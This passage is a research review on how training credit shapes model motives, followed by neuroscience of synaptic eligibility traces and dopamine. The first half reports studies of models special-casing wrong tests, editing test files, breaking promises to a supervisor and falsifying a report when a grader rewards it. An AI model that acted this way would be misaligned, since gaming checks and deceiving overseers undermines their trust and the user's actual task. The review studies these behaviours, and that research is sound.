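Other experiments keep the same update rule but change the circumstances in which the model learns a behaviour. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) describes one that began with a suggestion from Turner. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had to solve coding problems, each with a set of test cases that included a wrong one. It could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one. When the prompt told it to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, it special-cased the wrong test in 28% of its answers.

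The researchers removed every answer that cheated and checked many of the remaining 146 by hand. They trained one copy of the model on these answers with the instruction still in the prompts, and a second copy on the same answers with the instruction removed. On new problems of the same kind, the first copy cheated less than the original model, but the second cheated significantly more.

The reasoning before the answers probably explains this. Half of the answers mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one, the model considered working around the incorrect tests, then decided to implement the correct logic first. The model would normally have written less of this reasoning without the instruction in the prompt, so training on it taught the model to think about passing tests unprompted, and it sometimes acted on those thoughts.

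Turner counts the result as a success for the idea that reward reinforces the computations behind an action. It is a clear case of good outcomes strengthening a bad tendency. But the reasoning was part of the text that the model learned to imitate, so every suspicious sentence was a training target. One commenter pointed out that training on this text differs from strengthening whatever hidden computation produced the answer. The gradient favours any easy way to produce the same text, which could be a different computation. The obvious next step is to train on the answers without the reasoning, which would resemble the test of Turner's argument in which the update leaves out passages about the grader.

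Both copies learned by the same rule and only their prompts differed, so the difference in their behavior came from the training data. The result also depended on how often the model cheated before training. GPT-4.1 cheated a lot at first and cheated less after training on the honest answers without the instruction, though still more than a copy trained with the instruction. The tests used the same kind of problem as the training, so they show a stronger tendency to cheat on that kind of problem, but they don't show a general desire to pass tests.

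Azarbal, who ran the experiment, and colleagues have since developed a method, recontextualization, that reverses the effect. The model writes answers to prompts that discourage misbehaviour, and is then trained on those answers paired with prompts that are more tolerant of it.

### Asking for the misbehaviour

Inoculation prompting uses a similar trick when the training answers are bad. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2-7B on programs written to pass one visible test and fail on everything else. The model learned to write such programs. When every training prompt explicitly asked for a program like that, the model cheated less on ordinary prompts afterwards and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four wordings they tried, it did better than before training. Unrelated instructions worked much less well, so a mere difference between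 training and test prompts does not explain the effect.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, showed how selective this can be. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary questions in English, often still in capitals. When they included an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals. The same method also worked on behaviour closer to character than style. Models trained to write insecure code often start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant almost eliminated those answers, though it still wrote insecure code.

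Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. The push on a word's score is 1 − p, where p is the word's probability, so if the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.05 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.95 to 0.1. In three of Wichers and colleagues' settings and a second test of coding, instructions that more strongly elicited the bad behaviour before training tended to inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

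Surprise cannot be the whole explanation. None of the instructions made the untrained Qwen-2-7B cheat, presumably because it had not yet learned to follow instructions, but they still inoculated it. The model may instead have learned to cheat only when asked. Wording can also matter. In a test of sycophancy, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective.

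If the model has learned a conditional rule, the misbehaviour should return under the right conditions, and it does. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction about being evil. The copies later gave misaligned answers under several other system prompts, including a benign one. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) warns that restoring the original instruction, or a close paraphrase, can bring the behaviour back. A model might therefore pass an off-distribution test because the test left out the trigger.

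Inoculation changes the training data but not the credit rule. It can still affect structural credit indirectly, because the gradient depends on the internal activity that the prompt produces. If the prompt asks the model to cheat, the update may mostly change weights that matter when the model is asked to cheat. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same answers, one with the instruction and one without, and measuring how much each update changes responses to ordinary prompts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* tests a possible remedy, which trains the inoculated model to respond to prompts containing the instruction as it would to the same prompts without it.

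## Reward-seeking measured across language-model training runs

To test whether models were trying to please their grader, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changed what the models believed about the grader and measured how far their behaviour followed. Counting how often a model cheats can't answer this question, because a model can skip a difficult test out of habit, and a model that cares only about its grader will behave well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied the test to four checkpoints (saved copies) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

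Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be anything that scores or monitors the model, during training or afterwards. The definition covers a model that wants approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other aim.

### Teaching a model what its grader likes

The simplest way to change a model's beliefs is to write the new belief into the prompt, but capable models may suspect a trick. GPT-5.5 treated one such prompt as a test and wrote its code the way users preferred. The researchers therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the text of thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals that treat a false claim as fact. The documents described what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

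In early experiments, the documents covered the wishes of only one authority, and the test failed because a model could infer another authority's wishes from them. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law requires list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. A model that wants to help users could likewise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards.

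To prevent this, the researchers set two authorities against each other and trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The grader gap is the difference in how often the copies write comprehensions:

gap = rate(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − rate(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

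If the copies write comprehensions 80% and 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users instead would have a negative gap, and one that followed neither would have a gap of about zero. The team repeated the test with two other coding-style choices and with two more authorities, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Each authority had about 4,600 documents, and the sets matched in total length.

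### Checking the test on models with known aims

The researchers first trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified the favoured authority for all three. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and training shifted that preference towards users without fully reversing it.

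They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. For gpt-oss-120b, the average grader gap on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, which matched Redwood Research's impression that the training had affected this model less deeply. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models had learned something broader than that behavior. But the comparison was with the original models, which had no extra training, so it cannot separate the effect of learning to cheat from the effect of more reinforcement learning.

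### The shift during o3's training

For each o3 checkpoint, the team trained 36 copies to cover every style, pair of authorities and direction, and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The average grader gap grew over the run, whichever authority opposed the grader, while gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The rise in the grader gap was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but smaller and less certain on a set of ordinary programming exercises and another built around ethical dilemmas.

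Coding style has no moral weight, so Højmark and colleagues also wrote documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. They then gave the model a task that it could complete only by promising a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
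|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Percentages understate changes near 0% or 100%, so the researchers mainly measured coding style in log-odds. On that scale, the promise-breaking gap grows from about 0.7 to 4.2.

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time. Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore changed little, but learning that the grader rewards honesty almost stopped the lying. The early checkpoint became much more honest after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both discuss honesty at length. Results were similar on a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a regulatory report.

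This is better evidence about a motive than a count of cheating would be, because the same model became honest or dishonest depending on what it believed would earn approval. It also resembles the test in which an agent learns that its goal has moved. But the result applies only to situations like those tested, most of which were short coding tasks.

### Could something else explain the rise?

The measured preference for the grader might rise because later checkpoints learn more from the documents, which would make a slight preference look larger. The flat gaps between the other authorities do not rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and the leadership would show no gap however well it learned their wishes. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others, including that longer reasoning gives the model more chances to recall the documents, and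 concluded that none adequately explained the rise.

Chance differences between fine-tuning runs are probably too small to explain it. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%. But the five sets of documents overlapped heavily, and the rates would probably have varied more with fully independent sets.

Another measure of the same run changed little between the early and late checkpoints. In tests that revealed the grader's preferences through the prompt or files, both checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and acted on its preferences in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues trust these tests less because models can recognise them as tests. The evidence for an increase therefore depends heavily on the document method, and it comes from one run of one model.

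### No such effect in Olmo 3

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on o3 because its checkpoints are private. Ai2, a non-profit institute, released its open Olmo 3 models along with their training data and intermediate checkpoints (*Olmo 3*, 2025). In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

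One explanation is that the test failed to detect a real change. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times, and they warn that a null result on a new model may only mean that the recipe doesn't suit that model. A model can state an implanted belief when asked and still fail to use it during a task. The null result would be more convincing if the same documents produced a large gap in a version of Olmo trained to please its grader. vigji fine-tuned Olmo with adapters (small sets of added weights), while the o3 team updated all the weights. That difference is unlikely to explain the null result by itself, since Højmark and colleagues found large gaps in gpt-oss-120b with adapters.

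Olmo may also have had too little reinforcement learning for the effect to appear. It trained on roughly 100,000 prompts from four domains, according to the online guide *OlmoRL / GRPO*. o3's run was probably much larger, though OpenAI has not published the figures. Even training that taught Kimi K2.5 to cheat raised its grader gap by only 13 points, so the effect of a milder run could be hard to see. If o3's tasks were also more varied, that could have favoured reward-seeking, since Højmark and colleagues note that following the grader's preferences scores well across many environments.

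Olmo's reinforcement learning did change a related trait, how often the model remarked that it might be in a test. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* found that these remarks were rare after pretraining, became common with supervised fine-tuning, nearly disappeared when Olmo trained on human-style preferences between answers, and returned during reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the same data roughly doubled their frequency. Preference training may therefore have left Olmo with few thoughts about graders for reinforcement learning to strengthen, whereas the o3 checkpoints had no safety training.

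Noticing a test is also different from wanting to please whoever grades it. OpenAI calls reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside a scenario "metagaming." Metagaming increased during the o3 run as well, but a model can reason about its grader and still side with the user. Similarly, Olmo might have become more aware of tests without becoming more eager to pass them.

The credit rules may also have differed. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, a blog post by a member of the Olmo team, describes a variant of GRPO with a looser limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability, but OpenAI has not published o3's rule. Nothing in either study points specifically to the credit rule as the cause of the conflict. A weak test and a smaller amount of reinforcement learning seem the most likely explanations, because Højmark and colleagues' results show that both matter.

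### Changing only what earns reward

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, another OpenAI team, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, varied only one part of training, the reward. They wrote realistic conversations in 12 domains, such as law and engineering, with grading criteria for 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical study the model cited earlier really exists, and a good answer withdraws the claim.

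The researchers replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mix with these conversations and compared the result with a model that had the same amount of standard training. The new model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the new model did significantly worse on three.

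Even when all the new conversations were about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On programming problems that it could pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40%.

A control run used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the 15 traits. The control model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. The improvement therefore depended on what was rewarded, not just on exposure to the conversations. However, each model learned from its own answers, so the two did not train on identical text.

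The experiment was not designed to test whether credit assignment matters. Training on health answers must affect coding through structural credit, which changes weights that the model uses for both. Gradient routing could test how much the effect depends on which weights are updated. An experimenter could train two copies of the model on the same recorded health answers and rewards, confine one copy's updates to a small set of neurons, and then compare the copies' behavior on coding tasks with those neurons switched off.

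Better scores do not prove that the model came to value honesty, because graders also scored many of the outside tests, and a model that had learned what graders like would improve on those too. Some evidence suggests a more robust change. When a prompt pushed the model towards giving bad medical advice, its average score on five health tests fell by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the model with standard training. But a model could resist such a prompt because it expects a grader to punish bad advice. Running the contrastive test on this model, with one copy believing that graders reward honesty and the other that they reward flattery, would help distinguish valuing honesty from seeking graders' approval.

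The starting model also matters. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B with 100 steps of GRPO. They found much weaker effects on two other models, perhaps because their synthetic data was too poor to teach those models much or because newer models had less room to improve.

### Adding the credit rule to the comparison

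Measurements across checkpoints can show that what guides a model's choices changed during training, but not which part of training changed it. Between the early and late o3 checkpoints, the model practised more tasks, received more rewards and became more capable, while the same credit rule turned those rewards into updates. Comparing o3 with Olmo does not help, because their rewards also differed. The results of Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that changing the reward in even a twentieth of the training data can have broad effects.

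The proposed test of Turner's argument trains two copies of a model and gives one of them no credit for its reasoning about the grader. The contrastive test could still measure how the copies differ. Redwood Research's training of gpt-oss-120b is a promising setting because it widened the grader gap by 53 points, which leaves plenty of room to detect a difference.

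## Synapse experiments on three-factor plasticity

Engineers choose the credit rule for a language model, but neuroscientists have to discover the brain's rule by experiment. They mostly look for it at synapses, the junctions where one neuron (presynaptic) passes signals to another (postsynaptic). The strength of a synapse acts like a weight in an artificial network.

In the classic account, called Hebbian plasticity after the psychologist Donald Hebb, a synapse changes when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. In many experiments, the synapse strengthens if the presynaptic neuron fires a few milliseconds before the postsynaptic one and weakens if it fires a few milliseconds after.

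*Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* (Frémaux and Gerstner, 2016) uses the example of a rat in a T-shaped maze to show what Hebbian plasticity leaves out. Some neurons in the rat's hippocampus are active when it reaches the junction. Others in the striatum, a region that helps to select actions, are active when it turns left. Hebbian plasticity would strengthen the connection between them every time the rat turned left at the junction, whether or not it found food there. The food also arrives too late to affect a process that depends on timing differences of milliseconds.

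### The rule in symbols

A three-factor rule adds the missing signal and bridges the delay by splitting the change into two steps. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, write it as

de/dt = η × f(x) × g(y) − e/τ

dw/dt = e × M(t)

Here x is presynaptic activity, y is the state of the postsynaptic neuron, and f and g are functions that vary by neuron type. Joint activity raises the eligibility trace e at a rate set by η, and the trace then fades over a time τ. The synaptic strength w changes only if a third signal, M, arrives before the trace is gone. Dopamine is the usual candidate for M. A negative M, such as a drop in dopamine below its normal level, weakens the synapse.

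Suppose the rat's turn raises the trace to 1, and τ is one second. A brief pulse of dopamine one second later produces 37% of the change that an immediate pulse would. A pulse four seconds later produces only 2%. Every tenth of a second, the trace shrinks to 0.905 of its previous value, much like a TD(λ) trace with γλ = 0.9.

The lever agent's update has the same parts. After a press, each of its weights changes by α × A × (1 − p) × x, and each factor has a counterpart at the synapse:

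| Policy gradient | Three-factor rule |
|---|---|
| Input x | Presynaptic activity |
| 1 − p, how unexpected the press was | Postsynaptic firing minus its expected rate |
| (1 − p) × x, the gradient entry | Eligibility trace |
| Advantage A | Third signal: reward minus expected reward |

*Spike-Based Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Space* (Vasilaki, Frémaux and colleagues, 2009) derives this correspondence for neurons that fire with a probability that depends on their voltage. The trace rises when the postsynaptic neuron fires soon after an input, and falls when an input arrives and the neuron stays silent. These changes cancel on average, but in any one trial the trace reflects what the neuron happened to do, and the reward then makes the neuron more or less likely to do it again.

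A purely Hebbian trace does not subtract the expected firing rate. Vasilaki and colleagues compared rules with and without a Hebbian bias in a simulated rat that had to swim to a hidden platform. With the same network and reward, the standard policy-gradient rule failed, while a version with a Hebbian bias learned the task within 20 trials, about as quickly as real rats do. In the network, neurons for similar directions excite each other and form a single bump of activity, which sets the swimming direction. The researchers attribute the policy-gradient rule's failure to this coupling, because the rule treats each neuron's firing as a separate random choice.

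The length of the trace also affects how credit is divided among actions. Gerstner and colleagues imagine a baby who reaches for a bottle three times, one second apart, and gets it on the third attempt. If the trace's time constant τ is one second, the attempts get credit in the proportions 0.14, 0.37 and 1. If τ is ten seconds, the proportions are 0.82, 0.90 and 1, so the failures get nearly as much credit as the success. If the trace were much shorter than a second and the milk took a second to arrive, even the successful reach would get no credit. Theorists therefore expected traces for simple actions to last between 0.2 and 2 seconds, when there were hardly any measurements.

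### A window of two seconds in the striatum

Yagishita and colleagues (2014), in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines*, measured the window in slices of the mouse nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that receives a lot of dopamine. They used a flash of light to release the transmitter glutamate at a single spine, a tiny bump on the postsynaptic neuron that holds one synapse, and then made the neuron fire three times. They repeated this pairing ten times in about a second. Separate flashes activated nearby dopamine fibres for 0.3 seconds, at a delay the researchers could choose.

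After 15 rounds, the researchers checked whether the spine had grown, because growth is a good sign that the synapse has become stronger. It had grown only if the dopamine came 0.3 to 2 seconds after the start of the pairing. Dopamine one second before the pairing or five seconds after its start had no effect. The window closes because an enzyme in the neuron's thin branches quickly breaks down cyclic AMP, a molecule that dopamine needs for its effect on the spine.

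The result matches the theorists' range well but does not fit the equations exactly. In the equations, the trace is highest at the moment of joint activity, so immediate dopamine should work best. *Distinct dopaminergic spike-timing-dependent plasticity rules are suited to different functional roles*, a modelling paper, points out that experiments consistently find no change when dopamine arrives at the same instant as the paired firing. The real trace seems to need time to build up. In that paper's simulations of choosing between actions, delaying the dopamine quickly ruined learning unless the neurons for the chosen action stayed active in the meantime. Sustained activity may therefore partly bridge the delay that theorists expect the trace to bridge.

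### Separate traces for strengthening and weakening

A policy-gradient update uses the same gradient after good and bad outcomes, and only the sign of A differs. Synapses in the cortex appear to work differently. He, Huertas and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct Eligibility Traces for LTP and LTD in Cortical Synapses*, stimulated two sets of inputs to the same neuron in slices of rodent visual cortex. One set was active 10 milliseconds before the neuron fired a burst, and the other 10 milliseconds after it. Two hundred such pairings alone had no lasting effect. When the researchers then applied noradrenaline for ten seconds, the inputs active before the burst grew stronger and the others stayed the same. Serotonin weakened the inputs active after the burst and did not change the others.

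So there are two traces, and each needs its own chemical signal:

dw/dt = e₊ × M₊ − e₋ × M₋

The trace for strengthening, e₊, lost about half its effect after five seconds and all of it after ten. The trace for weakening, e₋, had disappeared within five seconds. These figures are approximate because each application of noradrenaline or serotonin lasted ten seconds.

He and colleagues also used light to make the slice release its own noradrenaline or serotonin for one second at a time. The release changed synapses when it came after a pairing, but not when it came before. In the most lifelike version, they gave 40 single pairings, 20 seconds apart, and followed each with a flash. A second set of inputs to the same neuron went through the same pairings, but ten seconds out of step with the flashes. Only the first set, whose pairings came right before the flashes, changed. Both sets shared the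 same neuron and chemical signal, so timing alone determined which synapses got credit.

The different durations of the two traces could help a network learn when a reward will come. In a simulation by He and colleagues, a network learned this by staying active until about that time. Suppose the strengthening trace starts at 1 and fades over five seconds, while the weakening trace starts at 1.5 and fades over two. If the network falls silent three seconds before the reward, the strengthening trace is at 0.55 and the weakening trace at 0.33 when the reward comes, so the synapses grow stronger and the activity lasts longer next time. If the network is still active when the reward comes, the weakening trace is larger, so the synapses weaken and the activity becomes shorter. Learning stops when the activity ends about 1.4 seconds before the reward, because the two traces are then equal when it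 comes. With a single trace and a signal that is always positive, the synapses would keep growing stronger.

The chemicals that can assign credit differ between brain regions. Dopamine had no effect on these synapses in visual cortex, but in prefrontal cortex it strengthened them, as noradrenaline did. Surprising events also trigger the release of noradrenaline and dopamine, so reward may not be the only thing that assigns credit to a synapse. Gerstner and colleagues describe a baby who happens to grab a colourful toy and finds it exciting to turn the toy around and put it in its mouth. If novelty acts as a third signal, the baby could learn to reach for the toy without a food reward.

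### Reversing a change in the hippocampus

In slices of the hippocampus, dopamine can reverse the direction of a synaptic change already under way. Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen, in *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine*, found that synapses weakened if the postsynaptic neuron repeatedly fired 20 milliseconds before the input. If the researchers added dopamine within about a minute of the last pairing, the synapses strengthened instead, but adding it ten minutes after the last pairing did not have this effect.

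The dopamine worked only if the synapses remained weakly active while it was present. Gerstner and colleagues suggest that this process may have more to do with making memories last than with learning from reward, which needs a shorter trace than the minutes-long one seen here. In other hippocampal experiments, a synapse stays eligible for about an hour to receive the proteins that stabilise a change. The term "eligibility trace" probably covers several processes, and a time window measured in one part of the brain may not apply in another.

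### Plasticity that spans seconds in both directions

The hippocampus also has a form of plasticity that does not fit the standard three-factor rule. Many of its neurons are place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot, called the cell's place field. Bittner, Milstein and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields*, found that a neuron can acquire a place field in a single trial when it produces a plateau potential, a long, calcium-driven electrical event. Inputs active within a few seconds before or after the plateau grow stronger, even if they neither made the neuron fire nor coincided with a rise in its voltage.

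Gerstner and colleagues nevertheless proposed a three-factor explanation. In the slice version of the experiment, many inputs were active together and raised the neuron's voltage by about 10 millivolts. That rise could have served as the postsynaptic factor, with the plateau as the third factor. They predicted that a single active synapse would not leave a trace.

*Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* (Milstein, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports evidence against this explanation in living mice. While mice ran laps on a circular treadmill, the researchers triggered plateaus in neurons that already had a place field elsewhere on the track. After a few laps, the field had usually moved towards the place where the plateaus occurred. Inputs active near that place had strengthened, and inputs active in the old field had weakened.

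The neuron's high activity in its old field could have caused the weakening. To test this, Milstein and colleagues artificially changed the voltage of neurons during learning, and found that this did not determine which inputs grew stronger. In their model, the direction of change depends instead on each synapse's current strength, with weak inputs becoming stronger and strong ones becoming weaker.

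Cone and Shouval (2021), in *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields*, turn this into a two-factor rule:

dW/dt = (1 − W) × T₊ × P − W × T₋ × P

W is the synapse's strength, from 0 to 1. T₊ and T₋ are traces that depend only on presynaptic activity, and P is a signal that the plateau triggers throughout the neuron. Learning stops when the two terms balance over a lap. If T₊ overlaps with P three times as much as T₋ does, the synapse settles at 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, whether it rises from 0.2 or falls from 0.9. With enough laps, the old place field disappears, whereas the maze agents of Brown and Young kept many of the values from their first stage of training.

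More recent slice experiments count against Gerstner and colleagues' prediction, but they complicate the two-factor rule. In *Dendritic, delayed, stochastic CaMKII activation in behavioural time scale plasticity*, Jain, Nakahata and colleagues stimulated a single spine five times and injected current into the neuron 0.75 seconds later. The spine's responses grew by 90% on average, while neighbouring spines hardly changed. However, the increase required NMDA receptors, which open properly only when glutamate arrives and the voltage at the synapse is raised. A small local rise in voltage might therefore still be part of the trace, even if an electrode in the cell body cannot detect it.

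Jain and colleagues also tracked CaMKII, an enzyme that had seemed a good candidate for the trace. They detected no CaMKII activity during the pairing. It appeared tens of seconds later and spread through the whole branch instead of staying in the stimulated spine. Blocking the enzyme even 30 seconds after the pairing largely prevented the strengthening. Some other marker must therefore have kept the stimulated spine eligible for tens of seconds, until a signal not specific to that spine arrived.

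The dispute is partly about the term "third factor", which Gerstner and colleagues reserve for feedback on the whole network's performance. A plateau counts if a surprising or rewarding event caused it, but it is also an event inside the postsynaptic neuron. The more important disagreement is whether a synapse can become eligible regardless of what the postsynaptic neuron was doing. Policy-gradient learning assigns credit to what a neuron happened to do. If presynaptic activity alone can make a synapse eligible, a plateau can give a silent neuron a new response. That would be a biological example of updates building new computations, the possibility that made Turner amend the claim that reward reinforces existing ones.

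### One signal for many synapses

Each dopamine neuron branches to many synapses, so its signal alone cannot pick out the ones that mattered. The traces provide some selectivity. Shard theorists imagined that a baby's reward circuits might strengthen every computation from the last 30 seconds. The striatal synapses that Yagishita and colleagues studied are much more selective, because they strengthen only when both sides are active within about two seconds of the dopamine.

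Irrelevant activity inside that window still gets credit. If a fan switches on just before a rat presses a lever for food, the dopamine also strengthens synapses from neurons that respond to the fan onto neurons that start the press. Drops in dopamine after unrewarded presses should reverse this strengthening over many trials, unless the fan always accompanies the reward, as the lever agent's lamp and tone did.

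Backpropagation avoids some of this imprecision by calculating a separate error signal for every unit. In the three-factor rule, that would mean replacing the shared M with a different Mᵢ for each neuron i. The brain would then need feedback connections that precisely match its forward ones, and it is unclear how it could maintain them. A less demanding proposal adds a fourth factor, an attention signal that limits eligibility to synapses likely to be involved in the task.

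Wärnberg and Kumar (2023), in *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia*, suggest that dopamine could carry several signals at once. Suppose a mouse reaches for a pellet with a horizontal error of 1 and a vertical error of −1. If dopamine carried only the sum of the two errors, the signal would be zero and no synapse would change. If separate dopamine neurons carried each error, different striatal neurons could receive different mixtures. A neuron that gets 80% of its dopamine from the horizontal source and 20% from the vertical one would receive a third signal of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a neuron with the opposite mixture would receive −0.6.

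Dopamine neurons cannot deliver such signals precisely, because each can reach up to 5% of the striatum and the areas they reach overlap. Wärnberg and Kumar argue that precision is unnecessary as long as different striatal neurons receive different mixtures of them. The connections leading out of the striatum can also change with learning, so a neuron whose dopamine mostly reflects horizontal errors gradually comes to control horizontal movement.

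In one simulation, a network had to produce a movement with four dimensions. When the dopamine signal was the same everywhere, the network did no better after 5,000 trials than one whose striatal synapses could not change. It did clearly better when different neurons received different mixtures of dopamine signals. The advantage disappeared if the simulated dopamine spread so far that every neuron received the same mixture.

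This shows that the idea could work, but not that the brain uses it. The simulation gave the dopamine neurons the exact error in every dimension at every moment, far more information than a reward provides. Part of the benefit may come from this extra information and part from the better division of credit, as with feedback on the steps of a maths answer. The movement also changed over about 20 milliseconds, and when the simulated dopamine was much slower than that, learning in the striatum did more harm than good. A model in *Dopamine modulation of spike-timing-dependent plasticity for spatio-temporal spike pattern detection* has dopamine fade over 200 milliseconds. Wärnberg and Kumar suggest that fast processes at the synapse could compensate for slow dopamine.

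### From synapses to wants

Slice experiments can show which synapses are eligible for credit, how long they stay eligible, and which chemical turns eligibility into a lasting change. This precision is hard to match in a living brain, because in a slice the experimenter can use the same activity and dopamine each time and vary only the delay between them. But the experimenter also chooses the pattern of activity, and often repeats it far more regularly than it would occur in an animal. Synapses could stay eligible for a different length of time in a brain with normal inputs and changing dopamine levels.

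A brain slice also has no behaviour to test. A stronger synapse in the striatum could support either pressing a lever out of habit or pressing it because the animal expects a food pellet, and the dendritic spine would grow the same way in both cases. A devaluation test can distinguish the two, but it requires a whole animal, whose choices depend on many synapses besides the one under the microscope.

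Researchers could connect the two levels by changing the window and testing what an animal learns. A drug that slowed the breakdown of cyclic AMP in the nucleus accumbens might keep the window open for longer than two seconds, though researchers would first have to confirm this in brain slices. They could then train treated and untreated rats with a useful cue one second before each reward and an irrelevant sound five seconds before it. If crude credit assignment produces a wider range of values, as shard theorists suggest, the sound should influence the treated rats' later choices more. Because the drug would probably also affect alertness and movement, some rats should receive it only after each training session, and researchers should test every rat's choices only after the drug has cleared.

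## Dopamine experiments on which actions and cues acquire value

Using optogenetics, researchers make an animal's dopamine neurons sensitive to light and excite them through an optical fibre. This lets them choose when dopamine arrives, so they can vary which action or cue comes just before it and see what the animal comes to pursue.

### Dopamine for a single movement

*Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment* (Tang, Paixao and colleagues, 2023) used optogenetics to reinforce movements that mice made spontaneously. Fifteen mice wearing wireless motion sensors wandered around an open box that contained no lever, cue or food. An algorithm sorted each mouse's movements into about 34 actions, and the researchers picked one as the target. Whenever the mouse performed it, 0.6 seconds of light pulses excited dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area (VTA),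 a part of the midbrain that supplies dopamine to the striatum. The resulting burst of dopamine was similar to what sugar causes in hungry mice.

The target action became more frequent within 10 to 15 stimulations. Similar actions also became more frequent, while very different ones became rarer. As training went on, many of the similar actions became less frequent again, and the target became the mouse's predominant action. The similar actions had not earned dopamine by mistake, because the system misidentified the target only about once in 98,000 triggers.

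Mice also made a transition between two actions more often if it had tended to happen during the stimulation or in the 1.2 seconds before it, but not if it had tended to happen afterwards. This fits the window of about two seconds at striatal synapses. To explain the effect of similarity, Tang and colleagues point out that similar actions activate overlapping groups of striatal neurons. If this overlap is the cause, the early spread is a matter of structural credit, because strengthening the synapses behind one action would also strengthen other actions that use them.

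Other mice had to perform two target actions in order, with any delay and any other actions in between. Fourteen of 15 learned to do this, but those that had naturally left a long gap between the two actions usually took longer. The slow learners first homed in on the second action, which came right before the dopamine. Meanwhile, the gap shrank, and once it was below about two to four seconds, they performed the sequence much more often and began to home in on the first action as well. An animal with a short credit window can therefore learn a longer sequence, as long as it sometimes performs the steps close together.

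Much of the change in behaviour was temporary. When the stimulation stopped, the mice performed the target action less often, though they still produced occasional bursts of it and quickly resumed when the stimulation returned. They also switched to a new target when the researchers reinforced that instead. These results don't show whether the mice were pursuing the stimulation or had formed a habit, because a mouse that stops getting dopamine can learn from each attempt that brings no stimulation. Distinguishing the two would require a devaluation test.

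### Where the dopamine goes

Dopamine can also give value to a cue. In *Dopamine neurons create Pavlovian conditioned stimuli with circuit-defined motivational properties*, Saunders, Richard and colleagues (2018) turned on a light and a tone together for seven seconds and used a laser to excite rats' dopamine neurons for the last five. The rats went through 25 pairings per session and never received food. In some rats the laser excited neurons in the VTA, and in others it excited neurons in the substantia nigra, a neighbouring region that sends dopamine mainly to the upper part of the striatum.

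Both groups learned to start moving when the cue came on, usually before the laser came on. Control rats that received the cue and the laser at separate times did not respond to either, so the dopamine alone did not make the animals move. The VTA rats approached the light, while the substantia nigra rats ran in circles without approaching it.

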